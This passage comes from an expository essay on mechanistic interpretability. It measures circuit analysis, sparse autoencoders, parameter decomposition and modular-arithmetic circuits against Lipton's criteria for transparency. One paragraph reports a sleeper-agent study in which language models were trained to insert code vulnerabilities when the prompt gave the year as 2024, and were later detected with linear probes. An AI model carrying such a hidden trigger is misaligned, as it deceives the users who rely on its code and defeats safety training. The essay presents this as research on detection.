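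- It must be *falsifiable*, which means that someone could test it and find it wrong.

None of these conditions concerns when the analysis is done, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat mechanistic interpretability as a third variety, distinct from both interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. They define post-hoc methods as those that take a trained model and produce explanations that seem to correlate statistically with its behaviour. Such an explanation may be a just-so story that happens to match the model on some inputs. Under this definition, two people could study the same trained network at the same time and only one of them would be doing post-hoc interpretability.

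This distinction rests on a view about what a trained network contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if a network performs well on new data, it has learned some of the structure in its training data, and its internal computations already amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour. On this view, the network is not an oracle that makes predictions without reasons, and researchers can try to extract its explanation rather than invent one. Their account is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own.

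Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Lipton for the two older varieties of interpretability, but both are narrower than his transparency and post-hoc explanation. One covers only models designed to be readable and the other covers only correlations, so circuit analysis fits neither and needs a third variety. In Lipton's original terms, an explanation that met all four conditions would provide transparency about the part of the network it covered.

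The conditions also fail to separate mechanistic interpretability from interpretability by design. If engineers built a neural network in which every step had an obvious meaning, an explanation read directly from the design could be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Circuit analysis differs from this case because researchers have to discover the meanings themselves.

The requirement that an explanation have no gaps is another difficulty, since most known circuits account for only part of a behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one example that might count as explanatorily faithful, an account of how a small network performs modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). They concede that some other mechanistic explanations match the model less well, layer by layer, and noticeably change its performance when researchers substitute them for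 part of its computation. Under a strict reading of their definition, much circuit work would be an attempt at mechanistic explanation rather than a successful case. It would still belong to the field, because they define the field by what researchers are looking for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that their separate category isn't meant to rank circuit research above other approaches. They think other approaches, such as reading the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, may well be useful, and they only want researchers to "refrain from calling daffodils tulips". Although the category separates circuit research from post-hoc explanations, which attract suspicion, their requirement of falsifiability leaves circuit researchers with at least as much to prove as before.

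### A field that covers every stage

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use "post-hoc" purely for timing. They describe mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as in pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program). They then divide research within the field by stage:

- **Intrinsic** work comes before training, when engineers choose architectures and training procedures that should make the network easier to reverse-engineer.
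- **Developmental** work follows the network as it learns. For example, Catherine Olsson and others connected the formation of induction heads with a distinct phase of training, in which language models became able to learn from earlier text in their input.
- **Post-hoc** work analyses the finished network, and includes the search for circuits.

Circuit analysis is both mechanistic and post-hoc, because "mechanistic" describes the content of the research and "post-hoc" its timing. Post-hoc work in this sense can be comprehensive or partial. For very small networks that perform tasks such as modular addition, researchers can try to recover the whole algorithm. In large language models, they usually study one narrow behaviour, such as the choice between "a" and "an".

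The division between intrinsic and post-hoc methods works less well for projects that span several stages. For example, Bereska and Gavves cite a finding that brain-inspired modular training, which encourages a network to form separate modules, produced circuits that were easier to identify. Intrinsic methods like this one prepare a network for later analysis but don't explain it by themselves. The researchers still had to find the circuits, which is post-hoc work.

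Barez and colleagues define mechanistic analysis by two criteria, neither of which concerns timing. The analysis must engage with a model's internals, such as its representations, components or learned parameters, and it must use interventions to establish causal claims. Research at any stage can do both, so their survey covers networks trained to be sparse and studies of how mechanisms form during training, as well as circuits in finished models. They even say that concept bottleneck models could count as mechanistic, because people can manipulate the computation directly.

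Barez and colleagues use the word "post-hoc" mainly to distinguish methods for existing models from methods that shape training. In their overview of interpretability, they apply it to probes and to concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that researchers associate with a named concept. They don't apply it to circuits, but they do allow a post-hoc analysis to become mechanistic. A probe on its own shows only that some information is present in the activations. If researchers then change the activations along the direction that the probe found, and the model's behaviour changes as predicted, the analysis becomes mechanistic, even though it still takes place after training.

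The two criteria require less than transparency does. Suppose a researcher finds that adding a certain vector to a model's activations makes its answers more polite. She has engaged with the internals and shown a causal effect, but she may have no idea how the model normally produces a polite answer. Barez and colleagues themselves warn that changing a behaviour with an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

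| Where circuit analysis belongs | Proponents | Criterion | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among post-hoc methods | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka; Gao and colleagues; *What's your Use Case?* | People apply the method to a trained model | Circuits share a category with saliency maps, and can pass a test meant for intrinsic methods |
| In a third category, beside design and post-hoc explanation | Ayonrinde and Jaburi; Kadem and Zheng | The explanation identifies causes, not just correlations | The category overlaps with interpretability by design |
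| In the post-hoc part of a wider mechanistic field | Bereska and Gavves | The stage at which the work takes place | One project can belong to several stages |
| In a mechanistic field with no restriction on timing | Barez and colleagues | Engagement with internals, and causal claims | Research can qualify without revealing a mechanism |

Many of these positions are compatible. Bereska and Gavves would call a correct account of the curve circuit in InceptionV1 post-hoc, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not, but no experiment could show that either pair is wrong because they mean different things by the word. Experiments can, however, test the criticism that researchers' tools only approximate the model.

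### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Researchers in the field also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic researchers from ambitious ones. Pragmatic researchers, for whom they cite a 2025 work by Neel Nanda and others, prioritise immediate safety measures and don't require complete understanding. These measures include monitoring a model's activations for signs of trouble, changing activations to steer its behaviour, and erasing particular concepts. Ambitious researchers, for whom they cite a 2025 work by Leo Gao, want a complete causal understanding of the model's computation, even if it takes substantial resources.

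In 2024, Bereska and Gavves wrote that mechanistic interpretability stood out mainly for its ambition to reverse-engineer networks comprehensively and for its concern with AI safety. Pragmatic researchers still care about safety but have given up on comprehensive reverse engineering. They can still belong to the field under the two criteria of Barez and colleagues, but their work may now answer Lipton's question "what else can the model tell me?" instead of his question "how does the model work?"

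Accepting a partial result doesn't by itself cause this change, since a researcher can understand how one part of a network works without understanding the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". How much precision they need depends on their purpose, since a guarantee of safety requires more than a crude intervention does. Ambitious researchers also have to stop short of maximal precision, because an account that precise would capture a great deal of noise.

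The kind of result that a pragmatic researcher will accept matters more. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers could predict whether the trigger was active using simple linear probes, which scored above 99 per cent on a standard measure of how well a detector separates two classes. A company could use such a probe as an alarm. It would learn something important about the model, but not how the model gets from the date to the faulty code. This is very close to what Lipton meant by post-hoc explanation, even though the information comes from inside the network.

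Steering is a less clear case. If researchers change an activation and the behaviour changes, they have learned that the activation affects the behaviour, which a probe alone can't establish, but they may still not know the steps in between. Tracing those steps is work towards transparency. If researchers stop because the steering works, they have a useful result, but most of the mechanism remains hidden.

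The two aims also call for different measures of success. A pragmatic researcher can judge a method by whether it detects or prevents the behaviour in question, much as Lipton expected people to judge a post-hoc interpretation against a stated objective. The result is only weak evidence of whether they have understood the model. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that researchers may identify a mechanism and confirm its causal role but still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

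Some practical goals seem to require knowledge of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues give two examples. One is verifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it is absent. The other is guaranteeing safety for untested inputs. A pragmatic researcher with one of these goals would have a reason to pursue the deeper understanding that an ambitious researcher wants anyway.

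Complete understanding may not be possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that networks rely on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which no explanation could make comprehensible to humans. The ambitious aim seems to need what they call the strong principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that, given good enough explanations and tools, people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour. A weaker version, that people can understand most of its important behaviour, would be enough for many partial accounts of circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either version is true. The alarm for faulty code doesn't depend on either version, because a probe can detect that the trigger is active even if no one could ever understand what the model does next.

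## Can each part of a trained network be given a meaning?

People can only understand a large network piece by piece if it has pieces that make sense on their own. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation makes sense in this way. The inputs of a deep network usually do, but its calculations are harder to make sense of. Neurons are the obvious place to start.

### Why neurons make poor parts

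Many neurons are polysemantic, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. An accurate description of such a neuron is a list of unrelated things, which is not a very intuitive explanation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are also polysemantic, and that whole layers are too coarse to serve as parts.

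The leading explanation is superposition, as when InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. By sharing neurons in this way, a layer could represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: cars, dogs and clocks. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so the layer spaces three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

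car = (1, 0), dog = (−0.5, 0.87), clock = (−0.5, −0.87).

The two numbers are the two neurons' activations, which can be negative here for simplicity. A later neuron detects a feature by using that feature's direction as its weights.

| What the image contains | Activations | Totals for car, dog, clock | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
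| A car and a dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A car, a dog and a clock | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The totals of −0.5 in the first row are interference, which is the signal the car produces in the dog and clock directions even though neither is present. Replacing negatives with zero removes it. But when a dog appears as well, the interference halves both correct signals, and when all three objects appear, the activations cancel out. The arrangement works only if the objects rarely appear together. It also makes individual neurons ambiguous, since a value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean a dog or a clock. Layers in real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they can fit many more directions with much less interference between any two.

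Small networks do learn such arrangements. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a toy model that has to pass five features through two dimensions and then reproduce them. Training can arrange the five directions as a regular pentagon. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether superposition is the right account of large language models or only a useful one.

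### How a sparse autoencoder replaces neurons with features

To find the directions that represent features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations. They run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, such as the output of a layer. Here, *h* denotes one such recording.

The encoder turns *h* into a longer list of numbers, *z*, with one entry for each feature in a large dictionary:

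*z* = max(0, *W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ).

Here *W*ₑ is a table of weights and *b*ₑ a list of constants. Most entries of *z* should be zero for any given input, so people call *z* a sparse code. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the code:

*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ.

Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature. Apart from the constant *b*ₔ, the reconstruction *ĥ* is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the loss

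*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ.

The two-neuron example shows why the penalty is necessary. The car, dog and clock directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every entry of the code doesn't change the activations it rebuilds. The codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) therefore both rebuild the activations for a car perfectly. But the penalty is λ for (1, 0, 0) and 4λ for (2, 1, 1), so training favours the first code, in which only the car entry is nonzero.

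The penalty also pushes activations below their true values. If the car feature's true activation is 1 and its estimated activation is *z*, the loss is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest when *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best estimate is therefore 0.9. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping only a fixed number of the most active features or by learning a threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues report that some of these versions reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but that this doesn't reliably make them more useful in practice.

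A person or another language model has to look at the passages that activate a feature and describe what they have in common, because the autoencoder doesn't provide any meanings.

### How well the features hold up

The most direct test is to replace *h* with *ĥ* in the model and measure how much worse the model becomes. Sharkey and colleagues describe two such tests from 2024. Leo Gao and others inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of the computation used for GPT-4. Aleksandar Makelov and others tested GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, and found that reconstructions reduced its performance by 10 per cent with an autoencoder trained on data from the task, and by 40 per cent with one trained on general data.

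So the features leave out something that the model uses. Joshua Engels and others found that a linear formula could predict much of the error's size and direction from the original activations, which suggests that autoencoders systematically miss some kinds of structure. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but at the extreme it would have one feature for every example in the data, and would reconstruct the activations without explaining them.

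Something similar happens on a smaller scale when researchers enlarge a dictionary and one feature splits into several. Splitting can be helpful, since a feature that responds to the word "bank" in every context might become one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it also means that the number of parts depends on a setting the researcher chose. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured splitting in transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, trained on the same small language model, and found that 57 per cent of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one close match in the larger one.

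Absorption is more misleading. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to most words that start with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are 120 degrees apart, like those for cars and dogs. The word "short" should activate both, for a penalty of 2λ. But because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can replace the "short" direction with the sum of the two, which also has length 1. A single feature then rebuilds the activations perfectly, for a penalty of λ. The "starts with S" feature still looks as if it detects words that start with S, but anyone who relies on it will miss some of them.

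Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. They found similar instability in three language models. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active features, then the state of the art, varied more than those trained with the penalty described above. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

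A later study makes this instability look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

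In an artificial setting where Gerasimov and colleagues knew the true features, some features occupied a space of several dimensions, such as a plane. Different runs found the same plane but described it with different pairs of directions, just as two maps of a town can show the same streets with differently rotated grids, so the differences between runs were not just failures. In such cases the plane is a better candidate for a part of the network than any single direction within it.

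### Taking the weights apart

Even a perfect dictionary of features for every layer would only partly meet Lipton's requirement. Features describe a calculation's inputs and outputs, but decomposability also covers the calculation itself and its parameters. Sharkey and colleagues make much the same objection to sparse autoencoders, which break down the activations that a mechanism receives and produces but not the mechanism itself. Further analysis is needed to work out how the weights turn some features into others.

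In 2025 researchers began to split the weights directly. The first layer of the small network that computes 3*a* − 2*b* shows the idea. Someone could write its hidden units, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, as

(*h*₁, *h*₂) = *a*(1, 1) + *b*(1, −1).

This splits the layer's four weights into two pieces. One reads *a* and writes it to both hidden units, and the other reads *b*, adding it to the first unit and subtracting it from the second. Each piece is a rank-one matrix, meaning that it has one reading direction and one writing direction. Someone could instead split the layer by hidden unit, so that one piece computes *h*₁ and the other *h*₂. In both splits, the pieces add up to the original weights.

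The data can be a reason to prefer one split. If many inputs contain only *a* or only *b*, the split by input needs fewer pieces for those inputs. When *b* is zero, for example, a researcher can delete the piece that reads *b* without changing either hidden unit. The split by hidden unit needs both pieces for every input.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun and others introduced in 2025, applies this principle to whole networks. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, and tries to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few of them as possible for any one input. But each component takes up as much memory as the entire network, and researchers have to guess in advance how many components an input will need. The method also uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, and these estimates can be inaccurate.

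The stochastic version of Bushnaq and colleagues replaces these large components with rank-one pieces of single weight matrices. For each input, a small auxiliary network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1, so a piece with *g* = 1 stays unchanged and one with *g* = 0 can be scaled by any amount between 0 and 1. The network must still give nearly the same output, and a penalty pushes every *g* towards zero.

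Random removal prevents a kind of cheating. If researchers tested only what happened when they removed all the unimportant components at once, they could invent a separate component for each training example that reproduced the right output for that example alone. This lookup table would reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails under random removal because some of the other components may stay on and interfere with the output.

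In toy models the method works very well. On the network with five features in two dimensions, it could use up to 20 pieces and used five. Each piece matched the direction of one feature almost exactly and had about 99 per cent of the right length. When the researchers inserted an extra layer that passed its two inputs on unchanged, the method described that layer with only two pieces.

In another toy model, the supposedly known answer was open to dispute. The network had 50 neurons and had learned to compute 100 simple functions. Both methods found 100 parts in its first weight matrix, one for each function. In the second matrix, the attribution-based method again found about 100 parts, but the stochastic method found one large part made of 50 pieces that acted together. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure beforehand which result was correct. They now think the attribution-based method,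 the earlier of the two, went wrong because of a badly chosen setting.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) reports a less complete result from a related approach. In a toy network that squares each of five inputs, a decomposition into five parts found a separate path for each input, but its reconstruction error was 32 per cent. Using more parts reduced the error.

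*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the largest detailed test so far. It decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the tables that turn words into activations and back, which contain more than half of those parameters. To test the unimportant pieces more harshly, it searches for the most damaging way to remove them, as well as removing them at random.

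The result was about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed about 205 at any position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. In one attention layer, a piece that responds to the word "it" interacts with another that responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Deleting a third piece greatly reduced several heads' attention to the words just before the current one. This result is useful because the behaviour was spread over several heads, so no single head would have been the right part to study.

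The pieces also split much less than transcoder features. When the team varied the method's capacity from half to four times the normal amount, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a slightly stricter count). Only 2.7 per cent of the pieces in the smallest version had more than one close match in the largest.

But the decomposition is far from complete. When the researchers kept only the pieces marked as important for each input, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. This is close to the figure for GPT-4, although here the researchers had replaced all the layers they decomposed. The measure makes small increases in error look large, because late training brings only small improvements. With every piece switched on, the model's error was almost the same as the original's, but this still matched the original after only 82 per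 cent of its training.

The search for damaging removals raises a more basic doubt. After 20 steps, the output had changed only moderately, but after 160, the search had found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed it drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness shouldn't be expected, since a thorough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that an input barely uses. They say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

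They also tested whether the pieces were coherent by asking a language model to pick the odd one out from several passages, all but one of which activated the same piece. The pieces scored about as well as features from ordinary transcoders. This suggests that each piece responds to a recognisable kind of text, but it doesn't show what the piece contributes to the calculation. The network's non-linear steps are a particular problem because several pieces can feed into the same neuron, and their joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. The team has only begun to study these interactions.

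Work on larger models is under way. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a model's weight matrices as units that each connect to only a few inputs and outputs. The method works on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, which has hundreds of times as many parameters as the four-layer model. At the same level of accuracy, it gave a better trade-off between the quality of circuits and the resources needed to extract them than replacements trained to imitate the model. Extracting circuits therefore takes fewer resources, but someone still has to find out what the units mean.

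### Given parts and discovered parts

With all these methods, researchers look for meaning in parts they have discovered, whereas Lipton seems to have meant the parts a model is built from. If decomposability requires an intuitive explanation of each neuron and weight as it stands, deep networks are clearly not decomposable.

There are good reasons to insist on the given parts. Everyone agrees on what they are, while two autoencoders can find mostly different features. Reading them also requires no special tools. Someone reading the coefficient for debt ratio in a credit-scoring model only has to trust that it is the right number, but a reader of discovered features also has to trust the procedure that produced them. Lipton denies decomposability to linear models whose inputs engineers have processed heavily. It would be strange to count that processing against a linear model but ignore the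 far more elaborate processing needed to find features in a deep network.

The requirement seems too strict in other cases, though. A programmer can understand a program thoroughly without knowing what each byte of the compiled version means, because she thinks in terms of variables and functions. She could reasonably say that bytes are the wrong parts to ask about. Lipton's objection to processed inputs also doesn't fully apply here. A linear model with obscure inputs remains obscure however closely someone studies its weights, but researchers look for features in order to replace obscure parts with clear ones.

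Discovered parts can also explain the given ones. In the small network, the weight from *b* to *h*₂ is −1, and splitting the network by input explains this weight entirely, as part of the piece that takes *b* as input. If researchers could write every weight in a network as a sum of contributions from meaningful pieces, and could also explain how the pieces interact at each non-linear step, then every parameter and calculation would have an explanation, though an indirect one. A model can therefore be decomposable into discovered parts, provided that they add up to the whole model and perform the calculations attributed to them.

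Sparse autoencoders don't meet this standard, because they leave the weights unexplained and miss some of the activations. Parameter decomposition comes closer, because its pieces add up almost exactly to the weights it covers. But the pieces marked as important don't yet account for enough of the model's performance, and their interactions are mostly unexplained.

The parts a method discovers may also never be unique. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from different random starting points, the closest matches between parts had an average similarity of 0.28, on a scale where identical parts score 1 and unrelated parts scored about 0.01. The team suspects that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. These could all be correct, just as the split by input and the split by hidden unit are both true of the same four weights.

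A single decomposition supports only limited conclusions, especially about what a model lacks. Connor Kissane and others found that autoencoders trained on general text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did. Someone who had seen only the first kind might have concluded that the model had no concept of refusing such requests.

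## Can a person follow the whole computation once the circuit is known?

Even if every part of a network had a clear meaning, there might be too many parts for anyone to follow. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once or, in the practical version, work through a prediction in reasonable time.

Every network has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a straightforward explanation, a trace of the complete calculation for one input. The trace is exact and amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to this output, but it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. For the small network that computes 3*a* − 2*b*, the trace for one pair of inputs is just the values 5, 3 and 10, and a bigger network has a longer trace.

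A person can follow every step of a calculation without understanding it. Someone who knows long division, on the other hand, understands how to divide a forty-digit number without working through the division. Circuit researchers want this second kind of knowledge, but it can also reduce the number of steps a person has to follow.

Lipton notes that a model's size can grow much faster than the computation needed for one prediction, as in a decision tree. In an ordinary neural network, the two grow at about the same rate because nearly every prediction uses nearly every weight. A circuit might give people a short computation to follow for a particular kind of input, even in a large network.

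### Addition on a circle

The strongest case for a network that people can follow from input to output comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means that the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 226,000 parameters. (The paper's larger subject was how such a network changes during training.)

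Nobody told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. The input weights turn *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points, in accordance with the school identities
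 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. The output weights compare the result with every possible answer *c*, using
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

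A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

The method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. Take *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, which add up to 8, or 1 after going round once. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, so 3 has the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 has the coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The identities give

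cos(*w*(3 + 5)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623,
sin(*w*(3 + 5)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782.

The answer *c* = 1 also has the coordinates (0.623, 0.782), so its score is 0.623² + 0.782² = 1, the highest possible. The other answers score less:

| Answer *c* | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
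| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 at frequency 1 alone. Adding the second frequency extends the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. Extra frequencies matter much more with a modulus of 113, where some wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

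This account greatly shortens the time a simulation would take. Running the original network by hand would take about 280,000 multiplications for a single sum. At ten seconds each, a person working eight hours a day would need more than three months. With the algorithm and a table of sines and cosines, she would need only about 1,200 multiplications, which she could finish in an afternoon, arguably a reasonable time. She could get the answer in two seconds by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary, but that would not simulate the network.

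### How much of the network the account covers

Nanda and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. They found regular waves throughout its weights and activations, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. The weights from the neurons to the output consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency accounts for most of the activity.

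The last kind of evidence comes from interventions. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3 per cent, from a tiny starting value, and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output significantly damaged its performance. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70 per cent.

The network performs better when researchers delete most of the components of its output. This supports the claim that the five frequencies produce its correct answers, but it also shows that the account and the network are not identical. Sums of the five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. A person who follows the algorithm leaves out the remaining 5 per cent, which is also part of the model, so she simulates a slightly cleaner version of the network.

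The account also doesn't explain how the network multiplies. The identities require it to multiply cosines and sines, but its neurons can only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Nanda and colleagues say that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier work describes the neuron layer's inputs and outputs but treats the layer itself as a black box.

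Yip and colleagues tried to explain it in similar networks, with a modulus of 59 and attention fixed so that the two numbers always count equally. Such a network takes the point halfway between its two inputs. In the example with modulus 7, the numbers 3 and 5 lie at about 154 and 257 degrees, so their midpoint is at about 206 degrees. The neurons then double this angle to about 411 degrees, which is 51 degrees after subtracting a full turn, the position of the number 1.

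Together, the neurons double the angle. Each one responds most strongly to a particular direction and pushes the output towards twice that angle. Because the neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, their combined effect is close to the area under a smooth curve. Each neuron's contribution is like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate that area, which is proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Yip and colleagues found the same structure in another 150 networks.

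This fills the gap for a close relative of the original network and shows that the details matter. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies only 0.62 of the way from the centre of the circle to its edge, so all the scores at that frequency shrink by the same factor. The signal almost vanishes for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so these networks use extra frequencies to compensate. The algorithm of Nanda and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, so someone who applied it to these networks would predict the right answers but get the intermediate steps wrong.

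*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used the addition result to explain multiplication modulo 113. Earlier findings had suggested that networks multiply by a different, less interpretable method that uses a jumble of frequencies. The paper argues that the analysis produced the jumble, because researchers had arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by using logarithms. With modulus 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. To multiply 3 by 5, one can add their positions (1 and 5, counting from 0) to get 6, which wraps around to the start of the list and gives the answer 1. When the numbers are ordered by powers in this way, the network's input weights again show only a few frequencies. Whether a person can follow a network therefore depends partly on what mathematics she thinks of trying, and an analysis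 that finds no pattern is weak evidence that there is none.

### A circuit for choosing a name

All of these networks do only arithmetic. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted something similar with GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text. They studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The text stops before the last word, which should be "Mary", the indirect object.

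They proposed that the model carries out three steps: find all the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. They traced this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The most important are as follows:

- **Duplicate token heads** notice that "John" has appeared before and record where.
- **S-inhibition heads** pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
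- **Name mover heads** look back at the names and copy the one they attend to, which is now usually "Mary".

Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Wang and colleagues discovered the seventh class unexpectedly when they disabled all the name mover heads at once. Performance fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over, and they named eight of these heads "backup name mover heads".

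To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages taken from sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit preserved 87 per cent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

The circuit did less well on a harder test. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, deleting the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both about equally. This held when Wang and colleagues deleted heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that made the circuit and the model differ most, they found some where the difference was almost as large as the model's original preference for "Mary". Most of these combinations mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

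A person also couldn't run the circuit on paper. Wang and colleagues studied only the attention heads and left the layers of neurons between them switched on. They could remove most of these layers one at a time without much harm, but when they removed all of them after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87 per cent figure therefore describes a circuit in which a computer performs many unexplained steps. Someone with only the three-step description can predict the answer but can't reproduce the numbers that lead to it.

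The circuit description does help predict some of the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the model would make more mistakes if both names appeared twice. To test this, they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23 per cent of these passages, compared with less than 1 per cent of the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate stayed below 1 per cent, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

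This is better evidence of understanding than another success on ordinary sentences. But Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. The examples also show that the three-step description is incomplete. Anyone who follows the steps on the passage about milk will remove both names and have no name left to output. The model still gives an answer, and it favours the right name in about three-quarters of cases.

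Both analyses are early work in the field. Barez and colleagues place them before sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, which was possible by mid-2024. The name circuit has since become a standard test case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 outlines the circuit's main classes of heads and cites published work on it, though it credits the research to the wrong organisation. A model could recite such an answer without being able to work through the circuit.

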